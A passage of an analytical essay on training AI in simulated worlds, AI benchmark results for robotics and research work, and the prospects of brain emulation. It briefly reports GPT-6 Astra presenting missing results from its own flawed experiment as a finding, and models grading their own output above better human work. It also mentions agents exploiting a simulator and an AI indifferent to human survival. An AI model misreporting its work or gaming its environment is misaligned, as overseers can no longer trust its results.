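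e / (1 − γ) + γd / (1 − γ)²

Errors in the rules matter more as the agent looks further ahead, because the second term contains the square of 1/(1 − γ). Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the largest possible return ten times as big but the second term about 100 times as big.

The effect is easier to see in a task with a single goal at the end. Suppose d is 0.001 and a robot succeeds in simulation 95 percent of the time. At each step, the simulator and the real world have at least a 99.9 percent chance of agreeing, so they agree for n steps in a row with probability at least 0.999ⁿ. As long as they agree, the robot does in reality exactly what it did in the simulator.

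| Steps in the task | Largest chance of a mismatch | Guaranteed success in reality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 94% |
| 100 | 10% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 32% |
| 5,000 | 99% | None |

A robot that acts ten times a second gets through 1,000 steps in under two minutes.

Most robots will do better than these guaranteed figures, because the calculation assumes that a robot never recovers from a mismatch. A robot that sees its hand stop a centimeter short of the cup can move it another centimeter. But the guarantee requires d to be small everywhere the agent might go, and a simulator that is accurate on average may not meet that condition. Training can even draw an agent to places where the simulator and reality differ completely, as it did when agents in OpenAI's hide-and-seek game learned to ride boxes.

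### Ways to narrow the gap

Engineers rarely know a simulator's physical settings exactly, so one remedy is to train the agent on many settings at once:

1. List the properties that are uncertain, such as friction, weight, motor delay and the position of the camera.
2. Choose a range for each one.
3. At the start of every training run, draw new values at random and don't tell the agent what they are.
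4. Reward the agent as usual, so that it does best by coping with all of them.
5. Widen the ranges as it improves.

Suppose a two-fingered gripper has to lift a one-kilogram jar and loses a little reward for squeezing hard. If the friction coefficient is always 0.5 in training, the agent will learn to press with about 10 newtons per finger, which is just enough. A real jar with a coefficient of 0.4 needs more than 12 newtons, so the agent will drop it. An agent trained on coefficients from 0.3 to 0.8 will learn to use over 16 newtons and will hold the jar, but it might crush a paper cup. An agent with memory can do better by testing its grip first and adjusting, much as DeepMind's AdA used early attempts to discover hidden rules.

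In 2019 OpenAI used this method to train a neural network to solve a Rubik's Cube with a robot hand. The training took place entirely in simulation and used about 13,000 years of simulated experience. A conventional algorithm chose which faces to turn, and the network moved the fingers. The real hand succeeded 60 percent of the time when the cube needed 15 turns, but only 20 percent of the time when it needed 26. So skill learned in simulation can carry over to a physical machine, but less reliably when the task is long. Random variation also covers only the properties the engineers choose to vary, so training on any range of friction values would not prepare an agent for rust.

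Engineers can also fit the simulator to the real machine. They record how a robot moves in response to a series of commands, then send the same commands to the simulated robot and adjust its settings until the two move alike. A small network can learn to predict any remaining difference. A good fit lets engineers randomize the simulator's settings over narrower ranges, which makes the agent less cautious. But the fit is only reliable for the kinds of movement they recorded, and two wrong settings can cancel out. For example, a simulated arm that is too heavy and has too strong a motor may move correctly until it picks something up.

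The last remedy is to finish training with real data. The robot tries the task in the laboratory, with limits on its speed and force, and the engineers continue training it on those attempts or on corrections from a human operator. Most of the learning has already happened in simulation, so this stage may take hours instead of years. It is compatible with the strong reading if real practice remains a small share of the total training.

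### What recent robots can do

The main reason to want a substitute for real robot data is that it is expensive. In *D2E*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025) needed 14 people and one month to record 335 hours of human play in 31 video games and other desktop programs. DROID, a robot dataset of similar size, took 50 people at 13 institutions a year. The D2E team trained a network on a sample of the desktop recordings to infer the key presses and mouse movements behind a video, then used it to label more than 1,000 hours of gameplay from YouTube. A model pretrained on the combined data and then trained on robot tasks succeeded 96.6 percent of the time on LIBERO, a standard set of tasks for a robot arm, and 83.3 percent of the time on a navigation test.

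Choi and colleagues conclude that skills from games transfer to physical tasks in the real world. The LIBERO result can't establish that, because LIBERO's arm is also simulated. It does show that practice at Stardew Valley and Grand Theft Auto can help control a very different body. But people played the games, so the result is stronger evidence for pretraining on records of virtual worlds than for letting an agent learn in one.

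General-purpose models have recently begun to control robots by writing code. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had nine of them control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands, while a separate controller kept it balanced. Each model had five practice runs per task and was then tested in rooms with a new layout and lighting. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that all nine could steer the robot through a warehouse, and that the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts overall. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and together they placed only five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. They could lift a box only by pressing it between the robot's palms.

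This robot's failures show that a model can have extensive knowledge of laundry and still lack the skill that training in a simulator would have to provide. They aren't evidence of a reality gap, because the robot operated only in simulation.

Laurente-Ticong also describes a test on physical robot arms, which had to stand three bottles upright. Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, taking a median of 16.6 minutes. The experimenters, a group called Robocurve, then gave it tools to change the arms' speed and send several commands at once. The same model succeeded in all 10 attempts with these tools, and the median time fell to 4 minutes. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the improvement suggests that some of what looks like missing skill comes from how the model is connected to the machine.

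Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has made similar progress, scoring 64.9 percent on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with its predecessor's 27.6 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Anthropic, as quoted by Zvi in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, says the model has also controlled physical robots as they solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap, although it had never explicitly trained on some of the robotics tasks. A video of successes doesn't show how often the robots failed. But if a model can operate a machine it never practiced on, general knowledge may close part of the gap between simulation and the real world that roboticists have been closing with better simulators.

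### Rehearsal in generated worlds

Carmakers and robotics companies also use simulation to test systems they have already trained. In February 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, announced a driving simulator built on Genie 3. It can generate dangers that cars almost never meet, such as a tornado. The Indian Express notes that the carmaker Rivian bought the simulation company Third Dimension to test its own self-driving systems. Google DeepMind's simulated humanoid in Genie 4 was also meant to try out robot scenarios before they happen in reality.

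Worlds like these have no true state that a program can check, such as whether the cup is on the shelf, so a person or another model has to judge from the pictures whether the robot succeeded. Things outside the picture are also missing. In a simulated shop, the next aisle doesn't exist until somebody walks into it. Mint gives the example of a shop where fish is going bad because of a broken freezer that no camera shows. A robot shopkeeper could not learn from the video to check the freezer.

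Engineers can check a generated world against a recorded drive. They can give the model the first few seconds of the recording and the steering and braking that followed, then compare the generated street with the recorded one. This is a fair test of the model's predictions for actions the driver took. It is a much weaker test for actions nobody took, such as braking a second later, which are often the ones engineers want to rehearse.

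Another reply is to build worlds that do have a state. Marble, a model from computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's company World Labs, creates a whole three-dimensional space at the start, so the next aisle exists before anyone visits it. The broken freezer would still be missing unless someone put it there, but the same is true of a hand-built simulator.

The objection is more serious for some uses of a generated world than for others. If a car hits a pedestrian in a generated street, engineers can examine the case and decide whether it could really happen, and a false alarm only wastes some of their time. If the car drives safely through a million generated streets, they learn much less, because the model may never generate the situation that would cause a crash. The risk is greater when an agent trains in such a world, because nobody examines each of its millions of attempts.

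### Software, where the two worlds nearly match

A coding agent can train with the same software that people use at work, so the d in the simulation lemma is close to zero. This makes coding the case where the fourth premise is most likely to hold.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, introduced the best-known measure of progress on such work in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The measure, a model's time horizon, is the length of task the model completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes people. METR estimates it by timing skilled people on a range of tasks, running the model on the same tasks, and fitting a curve to find the task length at which the model's success rate falls to 50 percent.

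In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimization, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

The exact number of hours is less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data, and the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version. But if METR's human times are off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons shift by a factor of 2.3 either way. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours, which is still more than a day's work.

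Epoch AI published a very different result in the same week. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six recent models tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch applies to its staff. No model met that standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did analyze a data center as well as a contractor would.

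### How both results can be true

Part of the explanation is that a model can meet most requirements and still often fail to meet all of them. If a piece of work has 20 requirements and a model meets each one 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, it will average 95 percent but meet all 20 only 36 percent of the time. An employer may reject the rest of its work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) make this point in *We tried to automate Epoch*, which covers an earlier round of the tests. The leading models averaged 65 percent in that round, but the three researchers would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision.

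The time horizon also sets a lower bar for reliability, since a model gets credit for a task length even if it fails half the tasks of that length. METR measures task length by timing people who are generally skilled but new to the particular code, and it estimates that someone who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. A task that takes a newcomer 27 hours might therefore take three hours for the employee who would otherwise do it.

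The biggest difference is in the tasks themselves. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes at length METR's list of ways in which its original tasks were unlike real work. A program could score all of them, none involved other people or agents, few required the careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalized mistakes. METR (2026) added in January that its tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes people months requires collaboration.

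Success on real work has also risen, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI could replace large numbers of office workers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed its researchers' own tasks without help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. These rates are well below what a 27-hour horizon would suggest, but they roughly doubled in seven months.

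Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap between benchmarks and real work. By his reading of the companies' data, models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusted OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Benchmark trends imply tasks 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. If knowing the code accounts for a factor of ten, all the other differences between a benchmark and a job account for a factor of three or four.

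Models can struggle with some kinds of coding as well as with judgment. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run its finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) lists success rates of 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure. Code that has to fit into a large system and keep working there has requirements that a quick test may miss.

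### Work that is hard to score

In terms of the simulation lemma, software work has almost no error in the rules but can have a large error in the reward. Code that passes the test suite gets full marks, even if the person in charge of the project would reject it. With γ at 0.99, a reward that is wrong by 0.05 at each step can make a return of at most 100 wrong by as much as 5, even if the rest of the simulation is perfect. Reducing that error requires a more accurate reward, since a more realistic world would leave it unchanged.

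Some of the failures at Epoch look like the work of an agent that never had to satisfy a demanding reader. In the earlier round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with a limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a chart too crowded to read. In the November round, Hong found that models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main results.

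METR's judgment tasks produced similar results. Its staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such work lacks the exact feedback that programming provides. Someone who chooses a research direction may wait a year to learn whether the choice was good, and even then people may disagree.

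Developers could pay experts to grade each attempt, as Epoch did, but an agent that learns from thousands of attempts needs thousands of grades. They could instead have a model grade the attempts, as DeepMind did with SIMA 2. Hong's results are a reason for caution, because the models ranked their own output above better human work. An agent trained on such grades would learn to produce output like the models' own.

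Models may still learn to do such work. METR rates evaluations designed by newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as borderline above its bar, whereas those designed by models a year ago were clearly below it. Epoch dropped one simple charting task from its tests because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Skill seems to spread from work that a program can check to work that it can't, but more slowly.

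Epoch's standard is also higher than the one that defines human-level AI. Most adults could not plan a research project or analyze a data center well enough to satisfy a specialist institute, so a model that falls short of its staff may still be well ahead of the average person. By contrast, the models could not put a shirt in a washing machine even in simulation, though almost any adult can do it and a camera can easily confirm that the shirt is there.

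## What brain emulation requires and how far it has come

A working copy of an adult's brain would already have the skills that adult had learned. If it had hands, it could load a washing machine without any training. No other route to human-level AI starts with so much skill. The fifth premise of the argument for virtual worlds is that making such a copy will take longer than building an AI some other way.

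*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulations from simulations. A simulation only has to match a system's outputs, whereas an emulation matches them through the same internal causes. In the report's example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary left out, it would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer would either remember the event or say that it didn't.

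### Mapping, recording and running

An emulation project needs a map of the brain's wiring. Researchers cut a preserved brain into slices tens of nanometers thick, image them with electron microscopes, and trace the neurons with software, as Bostrom described. In a step called proofreading, people then correct the software's errors, such as splitting one neuron in two or merging two into one.

Brain emulation also requires knowing how each neuron and synapse (a connection between neurons) behaves. To record neurons' activity, researchers can insert electrodes into a living brain or alter its neurons so that they glow when active. Nobody has yet recorded more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once, in any species. Recordings of larval zebrafish come closest, but they capture a few images a second at best, far too few to follow the fastest neurons. In mice, microscopes can distinguish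 single cells only to a depth of about 1.5 millimeters. For large brains, researchers will therefore have to infer most neurons' behavior from their structure and chemistry, which nobody can yet do reliably.

Finally, the model has to run on a computer and control a body, whether simulated or robotic, that sends sensations back to it.

| Species | Neurons | Wiring map | Most neurons recorded at once |
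|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, a worm | 300 | Complete for about ten worms | About half |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading unfinished | About 80% |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 in the brain | Complete | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimeter, partly proofread | About 1 million |
| Human | 86 billion | One cubic millimeter, with 104 neurons fully proofread | Small samples |

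### What a wiring map leaves out

Researchers published a map of the worm's wiring in 1986, but nobody has emulated a worm yet. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons, the project lead of the 2025 report, answers critics who cite this failure. He points out that a worm is hard to record because it twists as it crawls and its head swings nearly twice its own width every second. This is a good explanation for the delay, but it also shows that the map was not enough to emulate the worm.

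A simple model of a neuron adds up its inputs, loses some of the total as time passes, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The input to neuron i when neuron j fires is

input = W × n × s

Here n is the number of synapses from j to i, s is +1 if j excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them, and W is the strength of one synapse. Suppose neuron i fires once its voltage rises by 10 millivolts, and j connects to it through 20 synapses. If W is 0.6 millivolts, the input is 12 millivolts and the neuron fires, but if W is 0.4, the input is only 8 and it doesn't. The map gives the number of synapses but not W. The neuroscientist Macke, who helped build a model of the fly's visual system, told Michigan Public (2024) that a map shows how information could flow from A to B but not which route it takes.

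Some signals do not follow the wiring. In one experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, because neurons also release chemicals that affect cells they have no synapse with.

A map also shows the brain's connections at only one moment, but synapses strengthen or weaken over minutes and hours, and new ones form over days. Electron microscopy cannot show the same synapse before and after it changes, because imaging requires cutting up the brain. Most brain models therefore keep their connections fixed. A human emulation with fixed connections might hold a brief conversation, but it could not form a lasting memory of it.

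### What the fly models measured and assumed

The best test of how far wiring alone can go is a model of the whole fly brain that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024. Its ingredients came from several sources:

- **Measured:** the wiring of about 127,400 neurons, with more than 50 million synapses.
- **Inferred:** whether each neuron excites or inhibits others, based on software that predicts its neurotransmitter.
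- **Assumed:** that all neurons have the same electrical properties and stay silent until something stimulates them. The model left out direct electrical connections between neurons and most effects of chemicals such as dopamine.
- **Fitted:** one number, W. The team set it so that making the sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second drove a feeding neuron to about 80 percent of its maximum rate.

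The team then stimulated or silenced neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, report that 91 percent of 164 predictions were correct. That is impressive for a model with one adjustable number, W, and strong evidence that wiring determines much of a fly's reflexes. But the main tests covered feeding and grooming, two circuits that biologists already knew well, and the team had used the feeding circuit to set W. The model had no body and could not learn.

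Janne Lappalainen, Macke and colleagues filled in some missing values by training. They expanded the wiring of part of the fly's visual system into a network of about 45,000 neurons, then adjusted the strengths of its connections until it could detect motion in film clips. The trained network reproduced known responses of real neurons, and it depended heavily on the correct wiring. Even so, The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* reports that neuroscientists still debate how much structure reveals about function.

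In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly that walked toward food, stopped to clean itself and began to eat. Its chief executive announced that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) is more careful. The system combined Shiu's brain model with an existing simulated body in a loop:

1. Something happens in the virtual world, such as dust landing on the antennae, and the program activates the matching sensory neurons.
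2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. The program reads a few descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain toward the body, and turns their activity into commands such as "turn" or "groom".
4. Controllers trained to imitate real flies carry out the commands. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the loop repeats.

The team used only a handful of the fly's more than 1,000 descending neurons and chose by hand how strongly each one would affect the body. The visual activity in the video had little influence on the fly's behavior, and the model left out hunger, hormones and learning. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a script with three rules (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) would have produced much the same video. This criticism is fair, since the controllers could already make the body walk and groom. The project is useful engineering,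 but the video adds little to the evidence from Shiu's earlier tests.

Eon's model lacked a nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord, which a real fly uses to coordinate its legs. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, September 2026) maps both the brain and the nerve cord of a male fly. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) calls this the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. The map contains 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labor, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system allows for unprecedented* (MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology, 2026).

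Within days, enthusiasts were using the map to play video games. Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) describes one developer who fed images from the shooting game Doom to the fly's sensory neurons and converted neural activity into button presses. The developer hoped the fly would learn, so the program stimulated two dopamine cells whenever the player was hurt. In another project, the fly's brain controlled Super Mario, who jumped around and repeatedly walked into walls.

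In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) looked for the projects' source code and found that most of the projects he could check did not show a complete loop from sensation to movement. The fly that played Beat Saber, a game of slicing blocks in time to music, had been overtrained on one song and failed on others, so it made little use of what it saw. Other developers had trained a flexible network on top of the wiring map, or trained the map's own connections, so the training could have produced the skill with almost any wiring.

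In 2026, another group of neuroscientists connected a worm's neural wiring to the simulated body of a fly, attaching the body's sensors to the worm's sensory neurons at random. They then trained a separate network to turn the worm's neural output into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one, even though worms have no legs.

### The price of a human map

The simplest estimate of what a human map would cost multiplies the cost of one neuron by 86 billion:

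| Cost per neuron | Where the figure comes from | Mouse map | Human map |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | Proofreading alone for a rodent neuron | $70 billion | $86 trillion |
| $100 | Recent maps of small animals | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $10 | Schons's target for a $1 billion mouse map | $700 million | $860 billion |
| $1 | Projection for about 2030 | $70 million | $86 billion |
| $0.01 | Schons's target for a $1 billion human map | $700,000 | $860 million |

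The projection of about $1 comes from *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the same project. The projection assumes that costs will fall much faster than they have so far. The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in 1986, and recent maps have cost about $100 per neuron, so the cost has halved roughly every five years. At that rate it would take more than 30 years to reach $1 and almost 70 to reach one cent. Larger neurons also cost more to map. Proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron but can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which has many more branches.

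Newer methods give good reason to expect faster progress, however. In expansion microscopy, researchers swell the tissue up to about 20 times its normal size so an ordinary light microscope can show the connections. The research organization E11 Bio labels neurons with combinations of proteins, which give each one a distinctive color and make it easier to trace. Google's tracing program PATHFINDER reduces human proofreading by a factor of about 80. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that proofreading a mouse brain would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. An 80-fold reduction would lower that to roughly $90 million to $260 million. Schons now thinks researchers could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, though nobody has mapped one yet.

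He extrapolates that mapping a first human brain would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices. He also suggests that a first human emulation might cost tens of billions of dollars by the late 2040s. Both figures can be right only if equipment becomes much cheaper. He warns that the first human emulation could be delayed by 20 to 50 years, so his estimate runs from the late 2040s to almost the end of the century.

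Computers are a smaller obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a mouse neuron needs 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons need the same, a whole human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes, or the memory of 4,500 to 9,000 AI chips with 288 gigabytes each. Schons estimates that an emulation would need 20,000 chips, a small fraction of the number in the largest data centers. The chips would spend most of their time moving data, so the emulation might still run slower than a real brain.

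Researchers at Fudan University in China have run a model with 86 billion neurons on 14,000 chips. It ran at 1/120 of normal speed, so five minutes of brain activity took ten hours. But the researchers had guessed the model's wiring from an MRI scan, which cannot show single neurons, and gave each neuron far fewer synapses than a real one has. The experiment shows that computers can handle that many neurons, but it isn't evidence that anyone can copy a brain.

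### Hanson's case for emulations first

Robin Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* makes the best-known case that emulations will come first, though most of the book is about the society they would create. Like Bostrom and Chalmers, Hanson thought that copying a mind would require no theory of intelligence. He compared it to running an old program on a new computer. An engineer who writes software that imitates the old machine can run the program without understanding how the program works. An emulation would need fast computers, detailed scans and a good model of each type of brain cell, and Hanson expected all three within about a century.

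Hanson expected ordinary AI to take longer. He had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own specialties had moved toward human-level ability in the previous 20 years. They typically answered 5 to 10 percent, with no sign of acceleration. At that rate, covering the full distance would take 200 to 400 years.

Hanson's comparison with old software has held up fairly well. Shiu's team used mainly synapse counts, and no theory of how flies think, to predict how flies feed. But an engineer imitating an old computer can consult its manual, and no such manual exists for neurons. Of Hanson's three requirements, computers have advanced the most and models of cells the least. Scanning has progressed in 40 years from a worm's 300 neurons to a fly's 166,700, and a human brain has about 500,000 times as many as the fly's.

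His forecast for ordinary AI has done much worse. He based it on researchers' impressions of separate specialties, each advancing slowly by its own methods. Large pretrained models then improved many of those specialties at once, and AI systems now complete software tasks that take skilled people more than a day. They still fall short of an average person at physical tasks, but almost nobody would now predict centuries of further work. Emulation research has not stalled, so if the fifth premise is true, as seems likely, the main reason is that ordinary AI sped up.

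Emulation research has also had very little money and few people. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on its goals. A much larger effort might move faster, so the field's slow progress so far is weaker evidence of how hard the problem is than it would be if the field were well funded.

The first human emulations may also lack the skills that make copying an adult brain so useful. Schons expects researchers to combine data from many individuals, which would produce a generic brain instead of a particular person's. But a person's skills probably depend on the exact strengths of that person's synapses, so a model that combined several people's brains might not know English or how to load a washing machine. It would then need an education, perhaps in a virtual world, and would lose much of its head start.

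### The spillover argument

Bostrom doubted that emulation would come first because he expected early discoveries from emulation research to improve other kinds of AI before anyone had a complete brain scan. This argument applies even if one shares Hanson's doubts about ordinary AI. If finding the principles of intelligence requires studying the brain, that study should reveal them to AI designers too.

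The fly maps have revealed more about how brains work than about how to build AI. Mineault describes a ring of neurons that works as the fly's compass, with activity moving around the ring as the fly turns. He also compares the repeated wiring of the fly's eye to a convolutional network, an artificial neural network that applies the same operation to every part of an image. But engineers were using convolutional networks long before anyone had a complete fly map. So far, AI has helped brain mapping more than the reverse, since projects like the male fly map depend on AI to trace neurons.

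The most useful discovery for AI would probably be how the brain learns so much from so little data. Wiring maps reveal little about this, and the rules by which synapses change are among the hardest parts of an emulation to get right. Researchers may therefore find these rules late in the project, leaving AI designers less time to use them before the emulation is ready. This weakens the spillover argument, but it does not make emulation more likely to reach human-level AI first, because AI has been advancing quickly without such discoveries.

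An assessment posted online in 2026 estimated that the spillover from investing $100 million in emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. The figure is very rough, but so small a sum seems unlikely to matter much when companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI.

### Whether AI could speed up emulation

The same assessment concluded that emulation will probably come too late to affect the arrival of advanced AI. Its author expected AI to match people within 20 years, probably within five to ten, while even Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is more than 20 years away.

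AI could bring that date closer. A highly capable system might take over proofreading, design experiments and write better models of neurons. But people or machines would still have to preserve, stain and image the tissue. The 2026 assessment estimated that scanning a human brain in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes. Researchers would also want to test the whole process on mice first, because a scan destroys the brain and they might learn only afterward that it had missed something essential. Even with superhuman AI, the assessment's minimum was about six months, with more than a year likelier. Schons also doubts that gains from AI would multiply across the process's dozens of interdependent steps.

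Brain emulation can reach human-level AI before other approaches only if the AI systems that speed it up are themselves below human level. PATHFINDER is one such system, but it helps with only one step of emulation.

More powerful help could arrive in time if an AI became an excellent neuroscientist but still fell short of human level because it could not do things like load a washing machine. If it remained that uneven for several years, it could help people build an emulation of a particular adult, who could do such tasks from the start. This seems unlikely, because companies would have to work out how to scan brains, how to model neurons and what rules govern learning before they taught a robot to do housework.

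## How the result differs when emulations come first

Emulations will probably not come first, but it would matter if they did. An emulated engineer and an agent trained in a virtual world might do the same job equally well, yet want different things and respond differently to attempts to improve them. The table compares the two, assuming the trained agent's design is unlike the human brain.

| | Emulation first | Trained agent first |
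|---|---|---|
| Source of values | The person scanned | Rewards and training data |
| How people can predict it | From experience of other people | From tests and study of the network |
| Going beyond human level | Needs some further method | May need only more or better training |
| Speed | Depends on hardware | Depends on hardware |
| Cost of another copy | Mostly hardware | Mostly hardware |
| Legal and moral standing | Strong claim to count as a person | Disputed |

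### Inherited and trained values

Chalmers expected an emulation to have the same basic values as the person it came from. Those values would be imperfect, but in ways people understand well. Some of its other values might shift. For example, someone who wants to survive might care more about the fate of emulations once she is emulated.

Builders have less control over the values of an agent that learns, because they choose where it starts, how it learns and what earns reward, but can't directly choose the values it ends up with. Chalmers worried most about artificial evolution, since systems selected for reproducing themselves are not especially likely to defer to another species. An AI could also be dangerous without being hostile. Chalmers thought that if a very powerful AI valued scientific progress and was indifferent to human existence, we could not expect to survive in the long run.

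Greater intelligence might correct bad values. Immanuel Kant held that a fully rational being would also be fully moral, which suggests that a sufficiently intelligent machine might be benign whatever its origin. But David Hume thought a being could be perfectly rational and want almost anything. Chalmers leaned toward Hume, though he wasn't certain. If Hume was right, the source of an AI's values matters a great deal, which favors emulation.

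Competition could weaken this advantage. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, predicted that investors would lend money to copy capable people who were willing to work for very little and who valued life even when it was hard. A copy starts with the same values as its original, so the values of a few unusual volunteers could soon dominate. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) objected that Hanson had not taken this idea far enough. He argued that employers would copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life, so predictions based on how people usually behave would mostly fail. If Caplan is right, an emulation economy would run on human values that few people hold.

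### Familiar minds and strange ones

Anna Salamon described emulations as a relatively known quantity in a talk for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. But in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, she also compared the brain to spaghetti code, which is so tangled that nobody can safely change one part of it. People could predict an emulation much as they predict a colleague, without knowing how it works. Their predictions would be less reliable in situations that no colleague has ever faced, such as having a thousand copies.

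Engineers know a trained agent's learning algorithm exactly and can record every number in its network. But they lack a lifetime's experience of similar minds, so they may miss a weakness that would be obvious in a person, as happened with the Go program KataGo.

Shanahan (2012), in *Satori Before Singularity*, asked how different an engineered mind could be from a human one. He began with Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, we would not understand it, because understanding depends on a shared form of life. He then distinguished minds by how they handle the difference between appearance and reality. Infants cannot yet draw this distinction, but older children and adults can, so they know that they may be mistaken. Some people go on to wonder whether everything they see is an illusion. This leaves them with the idea of a self cut off from the world, and with puzzles about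 mind and body that philosophers have never settled.

Shanahan thought that the human brain is built to fall into these puzzles, and that an AI modeled on it would do the same however fast it ran. He thought an engineered mind might understand the puzzles without being drawn into them, a condition he called "post-reflective". Chalmers replied that these superior beings seemed to hold the Wittgensteinian and Buddhist views that Shanahan himself liked best, and joked that by the same reasoning they would certainly be dualists like him.

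Agents in a virtual world may have good grounds for dualism, so a mind without human biology might turn out more dualist than a human one. An agent that had read human philosophy could also simply pick up our philosophical puzzles from the text.

### Extendible methods

Chalmers called a method of creating intelligence extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. He gave having children as an example of a method that creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible. Emulation has a similar limit. Suppose an engineer can solve 80 percent of the problems on a test. A crude emulation of her might solve 50 percent and a better one 75 percent, but a perfect one would still solve only 80 percent.

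Machine learning doesn't have this built-in limit. Chalmers expected that if it produced human-level AI, people would soon improve the algorithm or extend the training and get something more intelligent than any human. In Go, AlphaZero surpassed the best human players by continuing the same training that had brought it to their level.

Pretraining on human records is a less clear case because Silver and Sutton see a limit in human data. Practice in a virtual world can improve a pretrained model further, provided the world has a way to measure work that is better than any human's. Virtual worlds could therefore be useful after AI reaches human level, even if the first human-level AI did not need them.

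The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers answered that his argument needed only a small extension, enough to get past human level, because the resulting systems would find better methods of their own.

He also thought that emulation would probably lead to an extendible method. People could modify emulated brains, learn from them, or have large groups of emulated researchers work on AI. Salamon likewise said that a world with emulations was not a stable state, since emulated researchers could design other AI faster than we can. At 1,000 times human speed, they would do ten years of thinking in less than four days, though their experiments would not speed up. Emulation might therefore delay superhuman AI only briefly.

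### A firm that needs a thousand engineers

Suppose emulations and trained agents both exist, and a firm wants a thousand engineers for a year. The hardware to run either kind at human speed costs $20,000 a year. Teaching the first engineer the firm's designs costs $1 million, and every copy made afterward already knows them.

Hanson told Gizmodo that an emulation's wage would fall to the cost of the hardware, plus its share of the training cost, plus whatever it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. Here that gives

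wage = $20,000 + $1,000,000 / 1,000 + extra = $21,000 + extra

If the firm made only ten copies, the wage would have to be at least $120,000.

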